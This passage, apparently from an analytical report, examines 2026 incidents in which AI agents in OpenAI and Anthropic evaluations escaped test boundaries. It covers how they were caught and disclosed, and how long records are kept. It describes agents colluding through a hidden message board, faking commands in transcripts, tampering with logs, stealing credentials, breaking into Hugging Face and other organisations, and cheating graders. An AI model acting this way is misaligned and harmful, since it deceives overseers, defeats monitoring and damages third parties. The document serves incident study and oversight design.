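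A good enough reviewer would also remove the incentive to disguise cheating. With the scores above, cheating is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches it less than half the time. If a flagged cheat scored −9 instead of −1, that threshold would fall to 10 per cent. However, a heavier penalty doesn't deter forms of cheating that the reviewer never catches, and it punishes honest attempts more severely when the reviewer flags them by mistake.

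Any use of the results also influences training to some extent. If a developer removes every task on which it sees cheating, the model still trains on the tasks where cheating went unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors inform training indirectly. Removing a task after 10,000 attempts influences training less than scoring each attempt, because removal is a single decision, while scoring gives the model 10,000 separate hints about what the reviewer can recognise.

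#### Compromises in use

Fixing or removing the faulty task stops further rewards for cheating on it without penalising the model for being caught. It does not undo what the model has already learned, so Anthropic rolled training back three days in February.

A developer can also teach the desired behaviour with new tasks. After early versions of Mythos Preview took excessive measures to get around obstacles, Anthropic added environments that penalise actions such as seizing extra permissions. It deliberately made these environments different from the tests it uses to check the model. They give no reward for completing the task, so an agent gains nothing by cheating unnoticed. Anthropic keeps its monitors as a final check and does not use them to choose between possible fixes.

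Some similar environments make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazier, and now believes this was a mistake. It later trained another version with more of these environments, starting from a point midway through Mythos 5's training. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased.

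Anthropic announced on 31 August that, for its riskier environments, it had adapted the classifier that stops attempts to escape a test. It said the classifier was "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring", but did not explain how. One possibility is to leave stopped attempts out of training instead of scoring them as failures. This would remove the penalty for being caught, but some of the pressure to hide would remain, because in the example above 90 per cent of disguised cheats would still be rewarded, compared with 10 per cent of open ones. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by then, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

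## From a flagged record to a confirmed incident

OpenAI's responders correctly traced the security alert of 27 June 2026 to agents that were using Artifactory, the software store, as a message board. Two weeks later, agents in another run of the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The alert had worked, so the failure was in how people acted on it.

### The steps after a flag

Suppose a classifier has flagged the invented accounting agent's login to the payroll supplier's database. Somebody now has to find out what happened and what to do about it:

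1. Check that the record is complete. The transcript may break off early, or a sub-agent's file may hold the part that matters.
2. Join related records, such as other runs from the same account and any other run that used the same password.
3. Reconstruct the sequence, with every record converted to the same time zone.
4. Look for effects outside the record. The firewall log shows whether the connection left the firm, and the supplier can say what changed in its database.
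5. Grade the severity.
6. Decide whether to stop the activity.
7. Notify the supplier, the customer and any regulator with a right to know.

Responders should start the sixth step before finishing the first five. If the agent is still running, it can use the password in the meantime, so they need to make a provisional decision at once and revise it as they learn more.

It is harder to check that a record is complete when the agents had reasons to alter it. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Yet agents had faked parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, by running a different command from the one they appeared to run. Both statements could be true, because an unaltered log is still misleading if it accurately records a fake command. On 19 July agents also read 956 stored secrets inside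 OpenAI, including credentials for the security tool that had raised that day's alert. After such a compromise, investigators need a second source of evidence that the agents could not reach.

Repairs can also destroy evidence, so the right order is to preserve the old storage before rebuilding. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it cleared the message board from the working system, but the responders had already preserved the old storage.

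Effects outside the record are sometimes publicly visible. The Next Web reports that two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the public internet in late August for signs of unauthorised agents. With no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's records, they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. OpenAI's agents had turned it into another message board in May.

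### How OpenAI lost seven weeks

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. It does not say who made each decision, so the third column below is partly inference.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Who could have stopped the run | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent use the message board, and some forbidden internet access | That team, or whoever ran the training | The activity continued |
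| 27 June | On-call responders had traced a port sweep to ExploitGym agents that were using the board and moving through the network | The responders, or the evaluation's owners | Advised that stopping was not required |
| 5 July | Responders had found that someone had administrator control of Artifactory | The leaders of the response | Took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
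| 7 July | The leaders knew about the compromise but not the board | Whoever approved the restart | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led back to ExploitGym | The responders | Began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | The responders | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

The decision not to stop the run on 27 June is easier to understand than it now looks, because ExploitGym is designed to have agents attack things and a port sweep from one of its runs was not strange in itself. But the responders had also learned that agents meant to work alone were communicating with each other and using Artifactory to reach other machines, which the exercise did not call for. Agents had obtained administrator access on 26 June, but they first ran their own plug-ins inside Artifactory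 on 29 June, so stopping the run on the 27th would probably have prevented at least that.

By 5 July somebody at the company had known about the message board for over a month, and the on-call staff had known for eight days. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July compromise. They treated the compromise as a security flaw. They removed the shared password, blocked the vulnerable routes and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. These steps were sound, but the leaders took no action on a group of agents that had learned to look for such routes.

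A hint of this came before the restart, around midday on 6 July, when the rebuilt Artifactory blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI lists the attempts in its reconstruction but does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), and a new board was running that afternoon.

The late-May sighting, the June alert and the July compromise all involved Artifactory. If the first two had been in a shared register of flags, a search for "Artifactory" on 5 July would have found them. This is the same method as linking transcripts through a shared file, applied to the company's own paperwork.

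Even after Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, OpenAI did not suspect itself. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, slightly overstates what OpenAI said, since the company concedes only that some signals could have led to an earlier response. Whether an earlier response would have prevented the breach depends on what OpenAI did in that response. A pause followed by the same repairs and restart might only have delayed the attack.

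The people with the most power to change the outcome may have been executives rather than responders. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that no further safeguards followed comes from the employees.

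### When to stop a run

Stopping a run makes sense if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the flag is genuine and the run will go on to do serious harm, *H* is the harm that stopping would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping. Suppose that losing a company's data scores 200, as in the earlier priority scale, and a day's delay to an evaluation scores 1. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.5 per cent. On 27 June, after the responders had confirmed what the agents were doing, few people would have put it lower than that.

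A developer still can't pause a run at every flag. In the earlier example, only one flag in 112 was true, so the developer would pause 111 harmless runs for each real incident, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. A short check by a person raises or lowers *p* before anyone has to decide whether to pause the run.

OpenAI now combines the two. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If those people cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

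On 19 July, the alert came at 12.03 (UTC), and responders began stopping runs at 17.37. In between, agents read the 956 secrets (14.43), took full control of the machine that Artifactory ran on (15.59) and created a new administrator account (16.48). With a one-hour limit, a pause would have come by 13.03, before all three actions, and could have prevented them if it had reached every agent involved.

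That assumption is generous, because OpenAI had trouble stopping everything. It did not fully block new ExploitGym runs until 20 July. On 23 July it reported that all work with the research model's family had ended, but it then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. The company is building a tool to halt evaluations by model or type, which responders evidently lacked.

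The new rule would help less with a repeat of 27 June if someone graded the alert as minor, because only the most severe alerts page people. OpenAI also plans to clarify who decides whether to pause, notify affected parties or approve a restart, but it has not yet said who. The restart decision is the most relevant to 7 July.

### Grading severity

A severity grade determines who gets called, how soon, and whether a law applies. Past harm is easiest to grade, but a response team also needs to grade what could happen next. On 27 June no outside company had lost anything, so grading the alert by past harm would have put it near the bottom of the scale, while grading it by what the agents could reach would have put it much higher. Similarly, the accounting agent damaged nothing but held an administrator's password to other people's payroll data.

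OpenAI's planned triggers include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security. None of these requires damage to have occurred. The framework was unfinished when OpenAI described it in August, and the company gave no grades or thresholds.

Experts often disagree about severity even when they have the same facts. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers independently graded ten incidents from a public database. They rated each incident on ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings, and also sorted the incidents by cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which the researchers compared with the answers of eight language models.

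For scales that run from low to high, the study used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ *wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ* / Σ *wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ*, with *wᵢⱼ* = (*i* − *j*)².

*Oᵢⱼ* is the share of cases that one rater graded *i* and the other *j*. *Eᵢⱼ* is the share expected if each rater had used each grade as often as they actually did but assigned the grades at random. Because the gap between grades is squared, a three-grade disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-grade disagreement. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

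The two experts' agreement score for harm severity was 0.31, which means their weighted disagreement was 69 per cent of the level expected by chance. They agreed more on the AI Act's risk levels, with a score of 0.56.

With the original instructions, several models matched or beat 0.31 on harm severity, but four of the eight scored below zero on risk levels, which is worse than chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' mistakes and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every scale. It also gave the same answer on repeated readings 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

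I would make a weaker claim than MIT, which concludes that language models can be about as accurate as people at this task. The researchers compared the models with the labels the experts had agreed on, but scored the experts by comparing them with each other before they had talked. Each expert would probably agree better with a label they had helped to write, so the experts' 0.31 is an easy score to match. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which they measured the improvement, and on some scales changing one answer moves the exact-match score by 10 percentage points. They plan a larger study with incidents held back for testing.

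The incidents were also public and already written up. A responder with a new flag has a partial transcript and no agreed account of what happened, which is probably harder for both people and models to grade. Across all the models and instructions tried on the risk levels, 57 per cent of the wrong ratings were too low, and in incident response those do more harm than ratings that are too high. A developer could reasonably have a model grade every flag several times, act on the highest grade, and leave any decision to downgrade to a person.

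Grades also go out of date. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, places the break-ins by Anthropic's models between April and July, but Anthropic later disclosed one from January.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis and its second

Anthropic moved faster once it started looking. It began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. At that point it had found only transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents on Friday. On Monday 27 July it notified its testing partner and tried to notify the three organisations, one of which it still had not reached when it published its account on 30 July.

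OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, while Anthropic let a weekend pass before telling the organisations its models had broken into. The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic was reading about finished runs, with no attack under way, and the break-ins had happened up to three months earlier. Three more days may have made little difference after that long, but the models had taken credentials, and any that still worked were a risk.

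The facts in the July post have mostly held up. The explanation has not. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software around the model. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement:

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Misconfigured tests and a false belief that the targets were simulated | Misconfigured tests, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
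| Mythos 5's upload to PyPI | The model believed the registry was part of the exercise | Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what it did |
| The internal research model | Stopped when it realised its target was real, a hopeful sign | May have stopped by luck |
| Opus 4.7's attack | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

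The third row best illustrates why investigators need to run a model again to learn what it tends to do, since a single transcript records only what it did once. In July the company noted that its newest model was the only one to stop by itself, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When the company later re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, the model carried on attacking in most runs. Such re-runs take time and require access to the model.

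Anthropic blames its overconfidence partly on its wish to disclose quickly. The same haste led it to use the search that missed the January incident. But if it had waited until September, the affected organisations would have gone two more months without knowing. Other developers also need early warning. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had gone public two days before. If OpenAI had said nothing until its technical report of 26 August, Anthropic might well have gone on running misconfigured tests for another month.

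It is better to publish the basic facts before the explanation is ready. A first notice can state which models were involved, what they did, to whom, when, and whether the activity has stopped. It doesn't need to include what the model believed. The Decoder reports that METR takes a similar view. A full investigation would cover whether the agent deceived people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, but a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

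The German wiki incident shows that a company may delay disclosure for reasons other than accuracy. According to The Next Web's account of reporting by Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about the edits for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) adds that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI could have given notice that its agents had edited somebody's website without first explaining why they did it, even though the breach may well have left it short of people to investigate.

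### Reporting deadlines

Three sets of rules now impose deadlines on parts of this process. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a number of days, but its voluntary code of practice does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

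The last column gives the date a first report would have been due if each rule had applied to the Hugging Face attack and the time limit had started on 20 July.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed for a first report | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 25 July |
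| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | 23 July |

The code also sensibly balances fast reporting against the time needed for diagnosis. The first report needs only basic facts. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

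#### Models used only inside a company

The Next Web points out that the European reporting duty applies only once a model is on the market, and the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face never was. But GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market, and its agents also took part. One ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. Their part in the attack might therefore be reportable even if the rest is not. OpenAI could reply that the tested version ran with fewer safeguards than the one it sells, and the Act does not make clear whether that makes it a different model.

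California's law does reach internal models. It applies to developers that have trained a sufficiently large model, released or not, and its reporting form asks whether an incident arose from internal use. The difficulty is its narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and this leads to death or injury
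- a catastrophic risk comes about, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the last kind could apply. The agents faked commands and tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated grader, and it could argue that cheating a grader does not show a higher risk of catastrophe. California's law may therefore not cover one of the most serious AI incidents on record. New York's final act uses most of California's definitions, so its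 coverage is probably the same.

#### Clocks that start with knowledge

The reporting deadline depends on which moment counts as knowing. If the compromise of 5 July already qualified as a serious breach involving OpenAI's model, the code's five-day period would have ended on 10 July, the day before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If the period began only when OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, the report was due two weeks after the attack began.

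New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also started the reporting clock when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The governor's office described the final act as starting the clock when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred. The earlier wording is stricter on a company that has the evidence but delays concluding that there was an incident, as OpenAI could have done in June.

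Neither wording applies to a company that has not searched its records. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January and April, but nobody at the company knew until it read the transcripts in July and August, so a deadline that runs from the company's knowledge could not have started before then. Under all three rules, a developer that searches its old records takes on duties it could have avoided by leaving the records unread.

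## Keeping and deleting the records

A company can also avoid those duties by deleting its records before anyone searches them. Companies usually delete records for better reasons, most often to protect the privacy of the people in them, but this still limits later searches.

A record's retention period is how long a company keeps it before deleting it. Deletion means removing every copy, including backups, so that nobody can recover the record, and it is rarely instant. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the screen at once, but according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, both companies may take up to 30 days to remove it from their systems.

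Restricting access to a record limits who may open it but, unlike deletion, does not remove the record. The company can later lift the restriction, a court can order the company to hand over the record, and a thief can bypass the restriction.

A legal hold is a duty to preserve records that may matter to a legal case, even past the normal retention period. Under zero data retention, the provider stores no prompts or outputs, so it has none to preserve under a hold.

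### The argument for keeping records longer

The argument has three premises:

1. People often discover incidents months after they happen.
2. Better reviewers arrive later, and they know about kinds of incident that nobody had described before.
3. Nobody can search a deleted record again.

If all three are true, a company that deletes its records quickly will never find some of its incidents.

The 2026 cases fit the first premise. Anthropic found its four break-ins up to seven months after they happened. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and the company began tracing the notes' origin in late July. It is hard to say how common such delays are, because incidents whose records are gone are never counted.

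The delay matters less if a developer searches often. Suppose it searches its whole archive every *I* days and keeps each record for *R* days. The share of records that still exist for at least one search is

*R* / *I*,

or all of them if *R* is at least as long as *I*. With one search a year, 30-day retention covers 8 per cent of the year's records, and six-month retention covers half. With a search every 30 days, 30-day retention covers them all. Frequent searching could therefore replace long retention if each search found everything that any later search would find.

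Keeping the records lets a developer find incidents later that today's reviewer can miss. If today's reviewer recognises half of the incidents, and a better one two years later recognises half of those the first one missed, a developer that kept its records will have found 75 per cent of the incidents, compared with 50 per cent if it had deleted them. The improvement may come from a better question, such as whether OpenAI's agents were talking to each other, as much as from a better model.

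The third premise is true of the record but not always of the incident, which may leave traces elsewhere. The victim may have its own logs. Two outsiders who had seen none of OpenAI's records found the edits its agents made on a German wiki. Such traces can show what happened to the victim, but they seldom include the agent's instructions or written reasoning.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that finding an old incident is worth the trouble of keeping the records. The benefit falls with time, since stolen passwords expire and damage becomes harder to undo. But old records are also useful for finding causes. To learn where Mythos 5's biased reasoning came from, Anthropic went back through its production models and training data as far as the Claude 4 series, which it released in May 2025.

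### The January incident under three retention periods

The January 2026 break-in, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, is a useful test of how long records need to be kept. The table allows for a break-in on any day in January.

| Retention period | When the record would have gone | Available when the July search began (23 July) | Available in August |
|---|---|---|---|
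| 30 days | By 2 March | No | No |
| Six months | During July | Only if the run took place after about 23 January | No |
| One year | January 2027 | Yes | Yes |

A thirty-day retention period would have deleted the January transcript long before August, along with the record of the earliest of the other three break-ins, which happened in April. A six-month period would have kept the records of those three but deleted the January transcript in July. Whoever assembled the files for METR would then have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

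Keeping the transcript for one year would have allowed enough time to find the incident, but might not have allowed enough to investigate it. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended, so a long investigation could still be under way when the transcript was due for deletion. Anthropic would need to exempt the transcript from deletion as soon as it identified the incident.

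The model is worth keeping along with the transcript, because a developer needs both to run the model again from points in the transcript, as Anthropic did with its internal research model. For the January incident, the model to keep is the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was involved. A company that saves transcripts may well discard old test versions of a model. Ezell and colleagues note that rebuilding an incident can require the same model version and software environment.

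One case isn't enough to determine the right retention period. If the July search had included the January transcripts, six months might have been just enough. The case is strong evidence against keeping test records for only 30 days, but much weaker evidence for keeping them for one year rather than, say, nine months.

### Objections to keeping records

#### Privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels, often assuming that nobody will read the conversation later. Companies usually say that they restrict access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, by default, no employee can read the business conversations the company must now keep. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

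This addresses the worry about curious employees reasonably well, but it does little to protect against a court order or a later change of policy. Some people also object to a company holding the conversation at all.

#### Theft

The longer a company keeps records, the more a single theft exposes. If traffic is steady, extending retention from 30 days to two years multiplies the number of stored records by about 24.

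Agent transcripts are especially attractive to a thief because they contain working passwords. In the invented accounting case, the transcript includes an administrator's login to a payroll database. A developer can reduce this risk by replacing each password with a code, using the same code wherever that password appears. A searcher could still see that two runs had used the same login, but a thief could not log in with the code. Any password that the replacement software fails to recognise would remain in the transcript.

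#### Contracts

Some customers can't easily let a supplier hold their data, even if they trust the supplier. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of the more than 100 organisations that spoke to the company work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports. They may also have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts if a new supplier stores data.

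A provider that insists on keeping records for a long time may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so long retention is difficult for one company to adopt alone.

#### Storage cost

Plain text is cheap to store. If the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's large scan average 10,000 words, as assumed earlier, they take up about 29 terabytes. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, storing them for a year costs about $9,000, compared with $360,000 for having an AI model read the flagged ones once. If they averaged 1.5 million words, as the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack may have, a year's storage would cost about $1.3 million. Screenshots, copies of the agent's software environment and old model versions take up much more space, so a developer may have to choose which of those to keep.

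#### Data-protection law

Under the storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purposes. The regulation doesn't set a period, so the organisation has to choose one and be able to justify it.

Searching for safety incidents can be a valid purpose for keeping personal data under the GDPR. But if a company could keep records because a better reviewer may exist one day, it could keep everything forever, which the GDPR's storage limit is meant to prevent. The company would have a stronger case if it named the searches it planned and deleted the records after the last one. The GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research and statistics, with safeguards, and it does not apply to truly anonymous data. Replacing names with codes doesn't make data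 anonymous if somebody can still link the codes to people.

### Why internal records are different

Most of these objections are much weaker for test and training records, which involve no customers and hardly any private conversation. The known break-ins by Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face all came from internal tests, so the best evidence for long retention concerns the records that are easiest to justify keeping. (Companies have also searched those records hardest, so they may hold a smaller share of all incidents than it seems.)

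Internal records can still contain personal data. In one of the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk, so the evidence of the break-in may include details of people who have never used Claude. Anthropic would have reason to keep one complete, tightly restricted copy for the investigation and to remove those details from the copies researchers use. Security tests also produce transcripts that explain how to attack real software, so attackers have a motive to steal them.

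Records of employees' use of AI are an intermediate case. Employees have some claim to privacy, but a company can tell them in advance that it stores and searches their work.

It seems reasonable to keep transcripts from testing and training for at least as long as the model, or a later model built on it, is in use. A behaviour learned in training can pass to later versions, and its origin may matter years afterwards. A much shorter period seems reasonable for customer conversations, because each additional month of storage exposes people who have done nothing wrong.

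### What agent developers should keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and for the software around it, including filters and classifiers. Each entry should include the time, location, version of the model or component, and anonymised identifiers for the user and session. A searcher could still use those identifiers to link the four runs that make up the attempt to steal a hospital's passwords.

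They also ask for details that a transcript may leave out:

- how the agent gained access to a tool, whether through the user's login, the developer's login or an account it created itself
- the state of the tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as what was in a shopping basket
- errors, and what caused them
- a log of changes to the model's training and to the surrounding software for each new version

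In the accounting case, the first item would settle the main question, because neither the user nor the developer had given the agent the login it used.

Under their proposal, developers would keep full logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needs them. They would keep logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when agents make purchases from users' accounts or help with financial decisions. This is a sensible way to limit storage. But if the transcript of the January incident had been given a short initial period, the incident would have been lost, because nobody knew there was anything to investigate.

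For zero data retention, Ezell and colleagues suggest strict eligibility rules, which could reduce misuse among the customers whose conversations nobody can search.

### What the companies keep

The main terms for business services are in OpenAI's guide for developers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and the documentation for Google's cloud platform. The main terms for the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, are on Google's safety site and in its privacy hub. In the table, an API is the interface through which a customer's software uses a model.

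| Service | Ordinary records | Flagged or reviewed records | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training | Conversations up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | July 2026 |
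| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Conversations up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | June 2026 |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months unless the user changes it | See below | Undated |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | April 2026 |
| Google, cloud platform, most Google models | No abuse log | Prompts up to 90 days | November 2026 |

According to the March 2025 version of its privacy hub, Google keeps Gemini app conversations that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original. Notebookcheck quotes the same limit from a later version. It adds that users can change the 18-month period to three or 36 months, or turn off automatic deletion, and that Google holds chats for 72 hours even with the activity setting off. On work and school accounts, the organisation's administrator controls these settings.

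A retrospective review of business traffic could therefore cover only the previous one or two months, except where a conversation had been flagged or the customer had chosen longer storage. If the April break-in had happened through a customer's API account and no classifier had flagged it, the transcript would have been deleted by July.

A different weakness of the consumer terms is that someone planning a crime can delete their conversations, which are gone within 30 days unless an automated filter has already flagged them. The archive therefore gradually loses the conversations that users most wanted to hide, while innocent ones may remain for years.

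#### How zero retention changed in 2026

For customers with zero data retention, the provider runs automated checks on each request separately and then discards the text. Anthropic decided this was too risky for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026 it required 30 days' storage for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for customers who previously had zero retention. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes Anthropic's prediction that the change would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

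Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only when many requests are viewed together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Any single version may look like an ordinary refused request.

The strict form of the rule lasted less than three months. On 19 August, OpenAI announced a way to look for patterns across requests while the customer keeps the text. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system and temporarily gave eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows the exception still in place in November, when it also covered Fable 5.2. It applies only to customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it.

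OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's eligibility for zero retention on a particular model by notifying the customer in writing. It may then choose between two arrangements. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI encrypts and stores the customer's content, and people do not read it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

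Zero data retention has exceptions even without an override. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* (May 2026) says that Google removes prompts, responses and identifying details before it writes the log. But if a customer has Gemini base its answers on Google Search, Google stores the prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the customer cannot turn this off.

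### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and the organisations using them to each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

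This duty would not have preserved the January transcript, because a general-purpose model in an internal hacking test is not a high-risk system on the market. Six months would have been too short anyway, and the log of events the Act requires need not include the full text of what the model read and wrote.

#### The New York Times order

A court can require a company to keep far more records than a regulator does. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The newspaper wanted to search the logs for copyright violations.

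OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered even deleted chats on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and ordinary API traffic. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored.

Wang refused to reconsider, and on 26 June Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright. The same reasoning applies to a safety search, because people who misuse a model have more reason than others to delete the evidence.

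OpenAI's general duty to preserve ChatGPT data ended after about five months. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, a law firm's summary, describes a negotiated change that let OpenAI resume normal deletion but required it to keep what it had already set aside. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* dates the new order to 9 October, while OpenAI says its obligation ended on 26 September. Willison (2025) notes another exception, for accounts the newspaper had flagged.

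In October 2025 OpenAI said it was still storing limited user data from April to September of that year. The data probably starts in April, before the order, because chats users deleted that month were still in their 30-day removal period when the order arrived. The newspaper's demand no longer covered conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

The case confirms the privacy objection to retention, since a court could stop the deletion of chats that users had already deleted. But such a hold is of little use for finding safety incidents. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. The company's safety researchers would therefore not be free to search the six months of conversations for any unnoticed incidents.

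### Storage designs between keeping and deleting

A developer can set different retention rules for different records. Several designs keep part of what a later search would need, and they differ in which incidents the search could still find.

#### Keeping flagged records longer

The most common design is to keep only flagged records for later searches. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for two years, and Google keeps flagged cloud prompts for 90 days. A later search can correct wrongly dismissed flags and connect flagged conversations from the same account. It cannot find anything the original filter missed, so it is nearly useless for a new kind of incident. When Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for 11 months on its contractor platforms, this design alone would have preserved nothing, because there were no flags.

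A developer can partly make up for this by also keeping a random sample of unflagged records. Suppose it handles 100 million conversations a month and keeps 1 per cent of them for two years. If somebody later describes a kind of misuse that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, each month's sample will contain about ten examples. That is enough to estimate when the misuse began and how fast it grew, although the other 990 cases each month are lost. A serious incident that happened only once would almost certainly be lost too.

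#### Keeping scores or summaries

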